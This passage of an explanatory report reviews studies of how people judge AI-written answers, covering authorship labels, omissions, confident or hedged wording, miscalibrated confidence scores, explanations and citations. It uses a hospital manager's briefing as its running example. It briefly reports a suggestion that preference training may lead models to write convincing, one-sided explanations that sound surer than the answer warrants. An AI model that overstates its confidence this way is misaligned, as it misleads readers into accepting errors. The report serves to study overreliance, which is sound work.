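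Ding and colleagues also kept a running estimate of each person's trust, based on whether they accepted each answer and how they rated it. The estimate didn't change after 16 of the 25 occasions when the answers got worse. But nobody saw the same flaws in a plainer layout, so the study can't show that good formatting hid them. We can't tell from the participants' remarks either, because Nisbett and Wilson found that people are often unaware of what influences them.

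### Who the reader thinks wrote it

A briefing may reach the manager under a colleague's name, with or without a note that AI helped to write it, and that label is another surface cue. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested whether such labels affect how well people judge reasoning. They asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 short comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation or an appeal to tradition. Each participant saw either no label or one of four labels, the same on every comment. People had actually written all the comments with AI help.

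| Label | Average logic rating of comments with a fallacy | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Participants rated the sound comments at about 3.8 whatever the label. The human labels raised ratings only for the bad arguments, so participants became worse at telling good reasoning from bad. This suggests that the labels did more than make people generous, because generosity should also have raised the ratings of sound comments, which had room to rise. In terms of signal detection theory, this looks more like a loss of sensitivity than a change of criterion.

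Participants who saw either human-led label also finished in roughly 25 minutes instead of 28, which suggests that they read less carefully. They were just as confident in their ratings as those who saw the AI labels, so asking readers how sure they are wouldn't reveal the problem.

The result for "human with AI assistance" is the most worrying for workplaces. Participants took this label to mean that a person had the ideas and AI improved the wording. If a colleague asks an AI system for a briefing, tidies it up and sends it round under her own name, "AI with human assistance" would be a fairer description. Her readers would give its reasoning unearned credit. An "AI" label also seems to offer little protection, since people who saw it rated the fallacies about the same as people who saw no label.

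These were short comments by strangers, and Nahar and colleagues had told participants about fallacies beforehand. The label in the experiment carried no information, whereas a colleague's name in an office can be useful evidence because the reader may know how carefully she works.

### What a complete-looking document leaves out

Checking every statement in a document can't reveal what the document omits. Suppose ten considerations are relevant to the hospital's choice between letters and texts, and a briefing covers eight of them correctly. A reviewer who checks each claim will find that they are all true, but she needs knowledge from outside the briefing to notice that two considerations are missing.

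A finished format can make omissions harder to notice. Separate headings for attendance, cost, preference and risks suggest that someone worked out what the decision requires and then covered it. A language model can produce the same headings without anyone having done that. Citations don't help readers find what is missing, because they support only the claims that the document makes.

The physicians in the diabetes study by Chen and colleagues described serious gaps in the model's answers. One answer discussed the side effects of metformin, a common diabetes drug, but played down the need to stop taking it before certain scans that use contrast dye. Another gave the pros and cons of a ketogenic diet but didn't clearly say that people with kidney disease should avoid it. An answer about low blood sugar left out when to eat sugar and when to call for help. A fourth correctly named two possible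 causes of high morning blood sugar but didn't suggest the 3 a.m. test that tells them apart. One physician said an answer could sound professional but still miss the context that makes it safe.

The physicians noticed these gaps because they already knew what a safe answer contains. A patient might see only a clear, well-organised reply. But Chen and colleagues didn't show these answers to patients, so they didn't measure how many would miss the gaps. Also, one of the models they tested, GPT-4-turbo, is from before 2025.

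Expertise doesn't guarantee that someone will notice an omission. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted mistakes. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors, so omissions weren't especially hard for these reviewers, who knew the subject. A manager without that knowledge might do relatively worse on omissions, since she can look up a claim she doubts but not one she has never thought of.

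Having a second AI model check the work doesn't reliably catch omissions. *One note in three* (2026) describes tests on notes that AI tools had written from recordings of medical consultations. Other language models read the transcript and the note and looked for problems. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when the notes had something missing.

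The researchers then tried having the checking model list the facts the note ought to contain before looking for each one. This caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. A single prompt that combined both steps caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Sensitivity (d') was about 1.2 for both, so the combined prompt caught more omissions mostly because it flags notes more readily.

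A clean result from such a checker is therefore weak reassurance. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a clinic's notes had an omission. A note that passed the list-based check would still have a 44% chance of having one. These checkers could also compare the note with the full transcript, while nobody checking a briefing on appointment letters has a complete record of what it should have considered.

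Readers may also tolerate omissions more readily than errors. Participants in Ding and colleagues' study rejected inaccuracy in tasks with a clear right answer, but they accepted incomplete answers to open-ended questions, where nobody had defined what a complete answer was. One participant wanted the risk analysis to be as complete as possible but admitted to not having the energy to read it all.

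## How length and confident wording affect belief

A long answer can reassure people even when the extra text doesn't help them judge whether it is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, which compared a model's own probability of being right with the estimates of people who saw only its explanation.

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. When a model answered a multiple-choice question, the researchers recorded its probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to 1. They took the most probable letter as the model's answer, and that letter's probability as the model's *internal confidence*. For short-answer questions, they asked the model whether the answer it had just given was true or false, and used the probability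 of "true" as its internal confidence.

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions from ten subjects, and GPT-4o-mini answered 336 trivia questions. All three models predate 2025. The researchers had each model explain its answers. The 301 participants, most without expertise in the subjects, each judged 40 answers. For each one, they read the question and the explanation, without the model's probability for the answer, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

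### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

The *calibration gap* is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well people's confidence and the model's confidence separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this separation with the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Like d', AUC measures sensitivity, but it is calculated from confidence ratings instead of decisions to accept or reject answers.

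In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read explanations in the model's default style:

| | Model's internal confidence | People's confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.160 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.137 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o-mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.024 |
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 |
| AUC, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 |
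| AUC, GPT-4o-mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.188 |

The discrimination gap was similar for all three models. The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the explanations told them apart only slightly better than chance. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than the rest. The calibration gap was large for the multiple-choice questions, where people mostly overestimated the models, and small for trivia.

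Some of the overestimation may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted a spread from low to high internal confidence, so they included many more hard questions than a random sample would. GPT-4o-mini answered 85% of a broader set of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who reasonably expected 85% would have looked 22 points overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which got about half right in both sets. It also can't explain the discrimination gap, because expecting too much of every answer doesn't change which answers a person rates higher.

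### Longer explanations raise confidence

In a second experiment, the other 179 participants saw explanations in nine versions. Each explanation began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and was long, short or just that phrase and the answer. The median length of long explanations was 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and that of short ones was 24 to 34.

People were more confident in an answer when it came with a short explanation than with none, and long explanations raised their confidence further. But they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, with moderate statistical evidence for no difference. In signal detection terms, longer text lowered people's decision criterion without changing their sensitivity.

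Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue to whether an answer was correct. Length couldn't have indicated correctness in this experiment, because the researchers paired the same answers with explanations of all three lengths. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether length indicates correctness in ordinary use.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

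Wording also had a strong effect. People's estimates were lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure", and highest after "I am sure". Would people judge answers better if the wording matched the model's internal confidence?

Steyvers and colleagues answered this with a simulation. They set two thresholds on the model's confidence and assigned "not sure" to answers below the lower one, "sure" to answers above the higher one, and "somewhat sure" to those in between. They then kept only the ratings from the second experiment where the person happened to have seen the matching phrase. Among these ratings, calibration error was 0.150 for GPT-3.5, 0.225 for PaLM 2 and 0.111 for GPT-4o-mini, and the AUC was between 0.65 and 0.69. The gap between people and the models had narrowed on both measures, and for GPT-4o-mini people were now better calibrated than the model.

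These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the thresholds that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, GPT-3.5's calibration error was 0.203 and its AUC 0.649, still better than with default explanations. Another possible problem is that a model asked to explain why it is unsure produces different reasons as well as a different tone. A further experiment with 81 people reduced this problem by having the model rewrite its original explanation to sound more or less sure, and the results were similar.

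Participants got better at judging the AI's answers, but their own answers didn't improve. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording didn't change this, because people who doubted an answer rarely knew a better one. The hospital manager is in a stronger position because she can look up a figure she doubts.

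### Why a model may sound surer than it is

Steyvers and colleagues offer two explanations, neither of which they tested. First, developers train models on people's choices between responses, and people tend to prefer longer and more detailed ones, so training may reward explanations that convince people, whether or not the answer is right. Second, once a model has produced an answer, it goes on to produce text that fits that answer, which usually means text that supports it.

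The experiment itself may have added to the effect, because the researchers gave the model its chosen answer and told it to explain that answer. A person given the same instruction would probably also write a one-sided case.

This evidence doesn't show whether the wording of models from 2025 and 2026 still overstates their confidence. A hospital can test its own tool by sorting a few hundred claims from past briefings into flat and hedged statements, then checking both groups. If 80% of the flat claims and 78% of the hedged ones are correct, the wording is almost useless as a guide to accuracy.

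People's response to confident wording probably depends less on the age of the model. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a June 2025 experiment with 5,151 American users of AI. Each person saw a staged screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the conditions used a wrong answer, such as a starting dose five times too high. Most of the screenshots also carried a signal of high or low confidence, unrelated to whether the answer was right.

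People who saw such a signal rated the answer's accuracy 3.77 out of 5 on average when the signal showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. They also rated correct answers 3.77 on average and incorrect ones 3.62. The arbitrary signal thus affected belief about as much as the answer's correctness did, though both effects were small. Participants rated only one answer each and had nothing at stake, so the study is weak evidence of how they would treat a tool they used every day.

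### What "I'm not sure, but" does

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges change what people do. The researchers had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most participants also saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, which the researchers had adapted from real Copilot answers from July 2023. The AI was right on four questions and wrong on four.

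One group saw no hedges. Another saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", on a random half of the answers, and a third saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The group without hedges agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time and had an accuracy of 63.9%. The first-person group agreed less often, 74.8% of the time, and had a higher accuracy of 72.8%. The impersonal group fell in between, at 77.6% agreement and 67.9% accuracy, and didn't differ significantly from either of the other groups on these measures, so the study doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones.

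When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the system hedged, 20.7% of those who saw first-person wording attributed it to the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal wording. Readers can take "It's not clear" as a statement about medicine, and those who do have no particular reason to distrust the AI.

An exploratory analysis separates the questions that the AI got right from those it got wrong:

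| | Correct answers when the AI was right | Correct answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| People who saw no hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

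Hedges reduced overreliance, but much of it remained. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw a first-person hedge still answered about half incorrectly, compared with about a third for people without AI.

The hedges were random, so they couldn't help anyone tell good advice from bad. They could only make people more cautious, and they seem to have done so. In the first-person group, a rough calculation from the table gives a d' (how well people told good advice from bad) of 1.26 for answers without a hedge and 1.29 for answers with one, while the criterion (how cautious they were about accepting advice) rises from −0.79 to −0.59.

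Caution improved accuracy here because the AI was wrong half the time. A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 when the AI was wrong. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same reactions would change overall accuracy by 0.1 × 8.4 − 0.9 × 3.0 = −1.9 points. For the impersonal hedge, the change would be −9.0 points. On these figures, a first-person hedge added at random helps only if the AI is wrong more than about a quarter of the time. The estimates are imprecise, and people might react differently to a more accurate tool, but they give hospitals a reason not to simply add "I'm not sure" to every answer.

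Hedging can also reduce demand for a system. People in the first-person group rated their willingness to use the system in future at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 in the group without hedges.

### When the displayed confidence is wrong

Some tools express confidence as a percentage instead of a phrase, and this number can be too high or too low. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had people identify whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People made a first choice, saw the AI's choice with a confidence score, and then made a final choice. The AI was a set of pre-programmed answers, 70% of them right. The groups differed only in the AI's average confidence score: 60%, 70% or 80%.

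The first experiment had 126 participants, 42 in each group. They did ten practice photos, answered questions about the AI, and then did 30 more, without ever learning which answers were right.

| Average confidence shown | People who noticed that it was wrong | Switched to the AI's answer | Switched to a wrong AI answer | Gain in accuracy from using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 12 of 42 | 40% | 30% | 6.5 points |
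| 70% (correct) | – | 57% | 28% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 11 of 42 | 70% | 41% | 7.2 points |

With an error of ten points in either direction, people lost roughly 40% to 45% of the benefit they could have had from the AI. Most didn't notice the error, and they trusted all three versions about equally. They had little way to tell the versions apart, because they could compare the AI's answers only with their own guesses.

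In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during the practice photos. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. With the overconfident AI, the rate of switching to wrong answers fell from 41% to 32%. But people also rejected more of its correct answers, and their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, which was not significantly different from the 7.2-point rise among people who didn't get this help. With the underconfident AI, the information did not significantly change what people did.

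People lost trust in the overconfident AI's answers as well as its confidence scores, although the answers were as accurate as before. Ideally, they would have just subtracted ten points from each score. It therefore seems better to correct the scores than to warn people about them. But judging city photos is a low-stakes task, and people may respond differently to a medical or financial score.

Warren and colleagues lean towards setting a chatbot's confidence score too low rather than too high when a developer can't get it exactly right. In their study, trust fell by an average of 1.42 points on a five-point scale when people learned that the chatbot had been wrong, and they reacted worse to errors that came with high confidence. An understated score spares users that disappointment. But in Li and colleagues' experiment, understating confidence reduced accuracy at least as much as overstating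 it, because people rejected good advice. Understating confidence makes sense where accepting a wrong answer is much more harmful than rejecting a right one, but not as a general rule.

### Number, phrase or a hedge on the doubtful claim

If the evidence for the 38% fall in missed appointments is weak, the tool could put a confidence score on the briefing, open with "I'm not sure", or flag only that figure as uncertain.

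A numerical confidence rating is precise, and the hospital can check it against the share of claims that turn out to be correct. Most of the eight people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. They took it as the chance that the answer was correct, the share of the answer that was correct, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked, so she wouldn't need to.

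These readings can give very different probabilities. If each of the briefing's four claims has an independent 85% chance of being correct, the chance that all four are correct is 0.85⁴, or 52%. A score of "85%" at the top could mislead a manager who takes it to cover the whole briefing. It would be clearer to score each claim separately and say what each score is the probability of.

Phrases are easier to take in, and they fit into ordinary prose. The trouble is that near-synonyms can have very different effects. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on an answer in a simulated trivia task, depending on the phrase that introduced it:

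| Phrase | Share of people who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" differed by 32 points, which few people would expect. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so some of the difference may be chance. Still, a developer who uses phrases to express confidence should choose a small set, give each one a fixed meaning, and test how readers interpret them.

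A tool that expresses the same doubt about every claim, whether in numbers or phrases, doesn't help readers decide which claims to check. Equal polish on every claim doesn't help either, because neither cue distinguishes accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The word "Verify" had the same weakness in Skitka's experiment, where it appeared beside every directive.

Now suppose that 80 of 100 claims are correct, and that the tool hedges only 25, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Then 40% of the hedged claims and 93% of the unhedged ones are correct. A manager with time for 25 checks would find 15 errors by checking the hedged claims, compared with about five if she picked claims at random. A specific hedge, such as "I found no study that reports this 38%", would help her even more, because she would also know what to look for.

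This works only if the hedges fall mostly on claims that are wrong. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that a model's probabilities can help place the hedges, but they tested only multiple-choice and short answers, not pages of analysis. Precise marking can also reassure people too much. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more, apparently without making them better at detecting errors. Marking it on the relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. A manager who came to treat the 75 unhedged claims as safe would miss the five errors among them.

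## What explanations and citations do to error detection

A tool that can't tell which of its claims are doubtful could instead give its reasons and let the reader judge them. The hope is that bad reasons are easier to spot than a bad answer. Suppose the hospital manager asks why text reminders would save £210,000 a year, and imagine two replies:

> **Reply 1.** Texts cost a small fraction of what letters cost, and hospitals send letters in very large numbers, so the savings add up quickly over a year.
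>
> **Reply 2.** Each text saves 81p, and the hospital sends about 260,000 letters a year.

Both replies support the same wrong figure. The manager could agree with every word of the first and still not know whether £210,000 is right. The second includes a number she can compare with what she knows. If her hospital sends 90,000 letters, she will see the mistake at once.

An explanation here means the reasons given with an answer. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates three qualities of explanations. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer, *plausible* if it makes sense to people, and *useful* if it helps them do their task. Reply 1 is plausible but useless for finding the error.

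### Explanations that make people agree

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when they saw an AI's explanations, but this didn't show that the explanations helped them spot its errors. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) compared eight such studies, and in all of them the AI alone was more accurate than the people, with or without its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When an AI is that much more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

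Bansal and colleagues ran a test in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Some participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 65% of the time. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence score, while other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the logic questions, it was a short argument for the AI's choice, which the researchers adapted from a textbook or wrote themselves. They wrote arguments for wrong choices in the same tone as arguments for right ones.

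People did better with the AI's help than they or the AI did alone, but adding explanations to the AI's confidence score brought no significant improvement. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the score alone and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the choice was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

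Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could judge those reviews correctly without help. Participants also learned the right answer after each review, so they could see the AI make obvious mistakes and rely on it less. The explanations for beer reviews had the same format and were just as easy to check, yet they did harm. An explanation that is easy to check therefore helps only if the reader can also recognise a mistake.

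In a sample of participants' own accounts, only 17 people, about 5% of those who had seen explanations, described using them to check the AI's reasoning. On the logic questions, where checking takes more work, the share was 2%. For beer reviews, 53% found explanations useful when an expert had selected the highlighted phrases, compared with 38% when software had, but the expert's selections didn't make participants significantly more accurate. A tool's designers could easily mistake that preference for evidence that the explanations work.

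### Reading the sources or reading the explanation

Those explanations were highlights and short notes, but a language model can write a fluent paragraph of reasons for almost anything. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested whether such paragraphs help people check facts. They used equal numbers of true and false claims, which other people had written from Wikipedia to fool readers. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

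Eighty people, 16 in each of five groups, judged 20 claims each. Some saw ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Others saw a paragraph from ChatGPT, which had received the same passages and stated whether the claim was true and why. The model was GPT-3.5, in the version available in mid-2023, and its answers were right for 78% of the claims. The results look very different for the claims it got right and the claims it got wrong:

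| What people saw | Their accuracy when ChatGPT's answer was right | Their accuracy when ChatGPT's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's case for each side | 73% | 56% |

Across all the claims, people who read the explanation did as well as people who read the passages (74% and 73%) and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Some said that an explanation had convinced them because it quoted the passages, even where the quotes or the reasoning were wrong.

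The passages were safer, but which aid gives higher accuracy on average depends on how often the model is right. If people kept responding at these rates, explanations would give higher overall accuracy whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. With a model that is right 95% of the time, readers of explanations would be right on 84% of claims, and readers of passages on 78%. Readers of explanations would still accept almost two thirds of the model's errors, which matters a great deal if those errors have serious consequences.

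Another group saw both the passages and the explanation, with citations linking the explanation to the passages. They took slightly longer than people who saw the passages alone (2.7 minutes), and most based their decisions on the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they were right only 43% of the time, which was not significantly better than with the explanation alone. With 16 people in a group, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of that size.

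The last group saw a *contrastive explanation*, in which ChatGPT argued side by side that the claim was true and that it was false. This removed much of the overreliance, but it also led people to miss many answers they would otherwise have got right. If we count a person as accepting ChatGPT's answer whenever she gives the answer its ordinary explanation supports, a rough calculation from the averages suggests that people became less ready to accept ChatGPT's answers but hardly better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones. The decision criterion rises from −0.76 with the ordinary explanation to −0.23 with the contrastive one, while sensitivity (d') barely changes, from 0.74 to 0.76.

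People's accounts of their decisions help explain this. Sometimes the argument for the wrong answer contained evidence for the right one. For example, the argument against the claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons was that it has 14. In about 27% of the accounts, people said they chose an answer because both sides had ended up supporting it.

More often, in about 42% of the accounts, people chose the side they found more convincing, and ChatGPT could argue convincingly for the wrong side. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers for career wins. The paragraph in favour repeated the claim, and the paragraph against correctly put him fifth. A reader who doesn't follow baseball can't tell which is right from two equally confident paragraphs.

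### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The Neptune paragraph contradicted itself, which anyone could see without knowing astronomy. Self-contradiction was the most common reason people gave for rejecting a wrong explanation in Si and colleagues' study, appearing in about 41% of their accounts.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, examined the effects of explanations, sources and contradictions in a larger experiment. (Kim also led the study of "I'm not sure, but".) They asked 308 American adults eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI whose text the researchers had generated with GPT-4o in summer 2024. Theta was right on half of the questions, but participants did not know this. Some answers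 came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to web pages, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but not search the web themselves.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
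| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The last two columns are rough calculations from the averages. Sensitivity starts below zero because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot test, so Theta's wrong answers seemed more plausible than its right ones.

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, they mostly lowered the criterion for agreeing, as longer explanations did in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. Links made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, so sensitivity improved while the criterion barely changed.

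Links alone led to the fewest accepted errors, but a tool may still do better to show an explanation too, because people rejected more correct answers with links alone than with both. At the rates in the table, showing both gives higher overall accuracy than links alone once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would get 74% of questions right with both and 69% with links alone. Someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting a false claim might still prefer links alone.

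Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted its answer. Theta answered yes on Brazil, for example, but then gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted it, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradiction helped because readers could spot it with some arithmetic and no outside knowledge.

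This is only partly encouraging, because seven times out of ten, people still accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. The contradictions also arose naturally on three questions rather than being assigned at random, and those questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions, which could help readers who miss them. But a consistent explanation can still be wrong, as nine of the twelve wrong explanations were consistent. If newer models contradict themselves less often but still make mistakes, readers will lose one of the few cues that help them notice errors.

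### What a citation vouches for

Links helped in this experiment, although participants opened at least one in only 22% to 28% of cases, depending on the version, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any.

A reader can check whether a citation is present, whether it is real, and whether it supports the claim. Suppose a link follows the claim that text reminders cut missed appointments by 38%. The manager can see at a glance that the citation is *present*, which is the only surface cue of the three. She has to click the link to find out whether the citation is *real*. To find out whether it *supports* the claim, she has to read enough of the page to see whether those hospitals really switched to texts and whether missed appointments fell by 38%. The lawyers who filed a brief full of invented cases were caught because their citations weren't real. A link to a genuine study of text reminders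 that reports some other figure would be real but wouldn't support the claim.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, all the links were real and relevant to the question. The linked pages also tended to be accurate, so those attached to wrong answers often didn't support them, and opening one could expose the mistake. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. People who opened links also spent about twice as long on the question, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. Because people chose whether to click, some of the difference may come from more careful people clicking more. Even after opening a link, people accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

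The links also improved people's opinion of Theta's wrong answers. Without an explanation, a wrong answer scored 2.81 out of 7 for how well it was justified. Adding three links raised this to 3.90, although people opened one only 28% of the time. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 47%. Some participants said that links made an answer more credible and that their absence was a red flag. Yet the links also made people less likely to follow wrong answers. A company that tested citations only by asking users for their impressions would see the improved opinions but miss this drop in how often people followed wrong answers.

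People may also misunderstand how the links got there. Kim and colleagues first ran a smaller study of 16 people using ChatGPT, in which one participant took a citation to imply "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". That would have been false in the main experiment, where ChatGPT generated the text and the researchers added links they had collected from a different product, Perplexity. Participants could not tell this from the answers.

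The experiment didn't include fake, broken or irrelevant links. Kim and colleagues suspect that such links could make a response look more trustworthy without helping anyone. In their smaller study, one participant became less confident in an answer after clicking its links and finding that some didn't open or led to nothing relevant. Bad links would presumably do the most harm to the majority of users, who don't click them.

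How often citations support the text next to them therefore matters a lot. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Liu and co-workers, in which people checked the output of popular AI search engines and often found inaccurate citations and unsupported statements. The products have changed so much since then that this result is not good evidence for or against a tool in 2026.

A hospital auditing its own tool should calculate both the share of citations that support the sentence they follow and the share of factual sentences that have at least one supporting citation. Both are needed because a tool could improve the first figure simply by citing less. For example, if a set of briefings contains 50 factual sentences, 30 of them have one citation each, and 27 of those citations support their sentence, the first figure is 90% but the second is only 54%.

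The auditors need a reasonably large sample, and they have to compare each cited page with the exact sentence it is meant to support. Checking that a link works, or that the page is about text reminders, shows only whether the citation is real.

### When the evidence is on the same screen

People don't always ignore evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two documents that participants could open in the same window with a click. Participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The AI was Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model from 2024, and it was wrong on half the claims.

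This time, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Warren and colleagues think placing the documents inside the task made much of the difference. Other features of the study probably contributed too. After each claim, participants reported which information they had used, with "evidence" as one option, and that may have reminded them to check the documents.

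One group also read an explanation of the AI's verdict, a second read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third got only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. The explanations reduced how much people read. In the third group, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those who read about the verdict and 55% of those who read about the uncertainty. But the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdict:

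| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
| None | 73% | 36% |

Sensitivity is about 1.0 in all three groups. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when the evidence is available. That seems fair, and their results do differ from Si and colleagues'. However, all participants had the evidence, so the study can't show how much it helped.

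Rejecting the AI was also unusually easy because participants could choose "do more research" without doing any, whereas a manager would have to find the time. Checking could be quick too, because the explanations quoted lines that a reader could often compare with the document in seconds. For the claim that windmills never generate as much energy as it takes to build them, one such line was a denial that a professor had said so.

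People who read the evidence still had to judge its quality. The researchers had hidden the names of the sources, and participants complained. Some instead gave more credit to documents that contained statistics. A precise figure can work as a surface cue in a source, just as it can in the AI's answer.

### Whether checking is cheaper than redoing the task

These results suggest that an explanation helps people catch errors when checking it takes less work than redoing the task and they can recognize a mistake. Otherwise it mostly persuades them to accept the answer. Reply 2 meets both conditions, since the manager needs only her hospital's letter count. An argument for one answer to a logic question usually meets neither, because judging the argument is about as hard as solving the problem. The retrieved Wikipedia passages were a borderline case. They reduced overreliance, but reading them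 took two and a half minutes because people were more or less doing the research themselves.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested a kind of AI that should do well by this rule. A *concept bottleneck model* first detects whether an input has certain features that people can understand, then predicts from those features alone, so its explanation is faithful by design. In their first study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. The model's output showed whether it had detected each of six features, such as time pressure or a request for a reply, and participants could compare these with the email.

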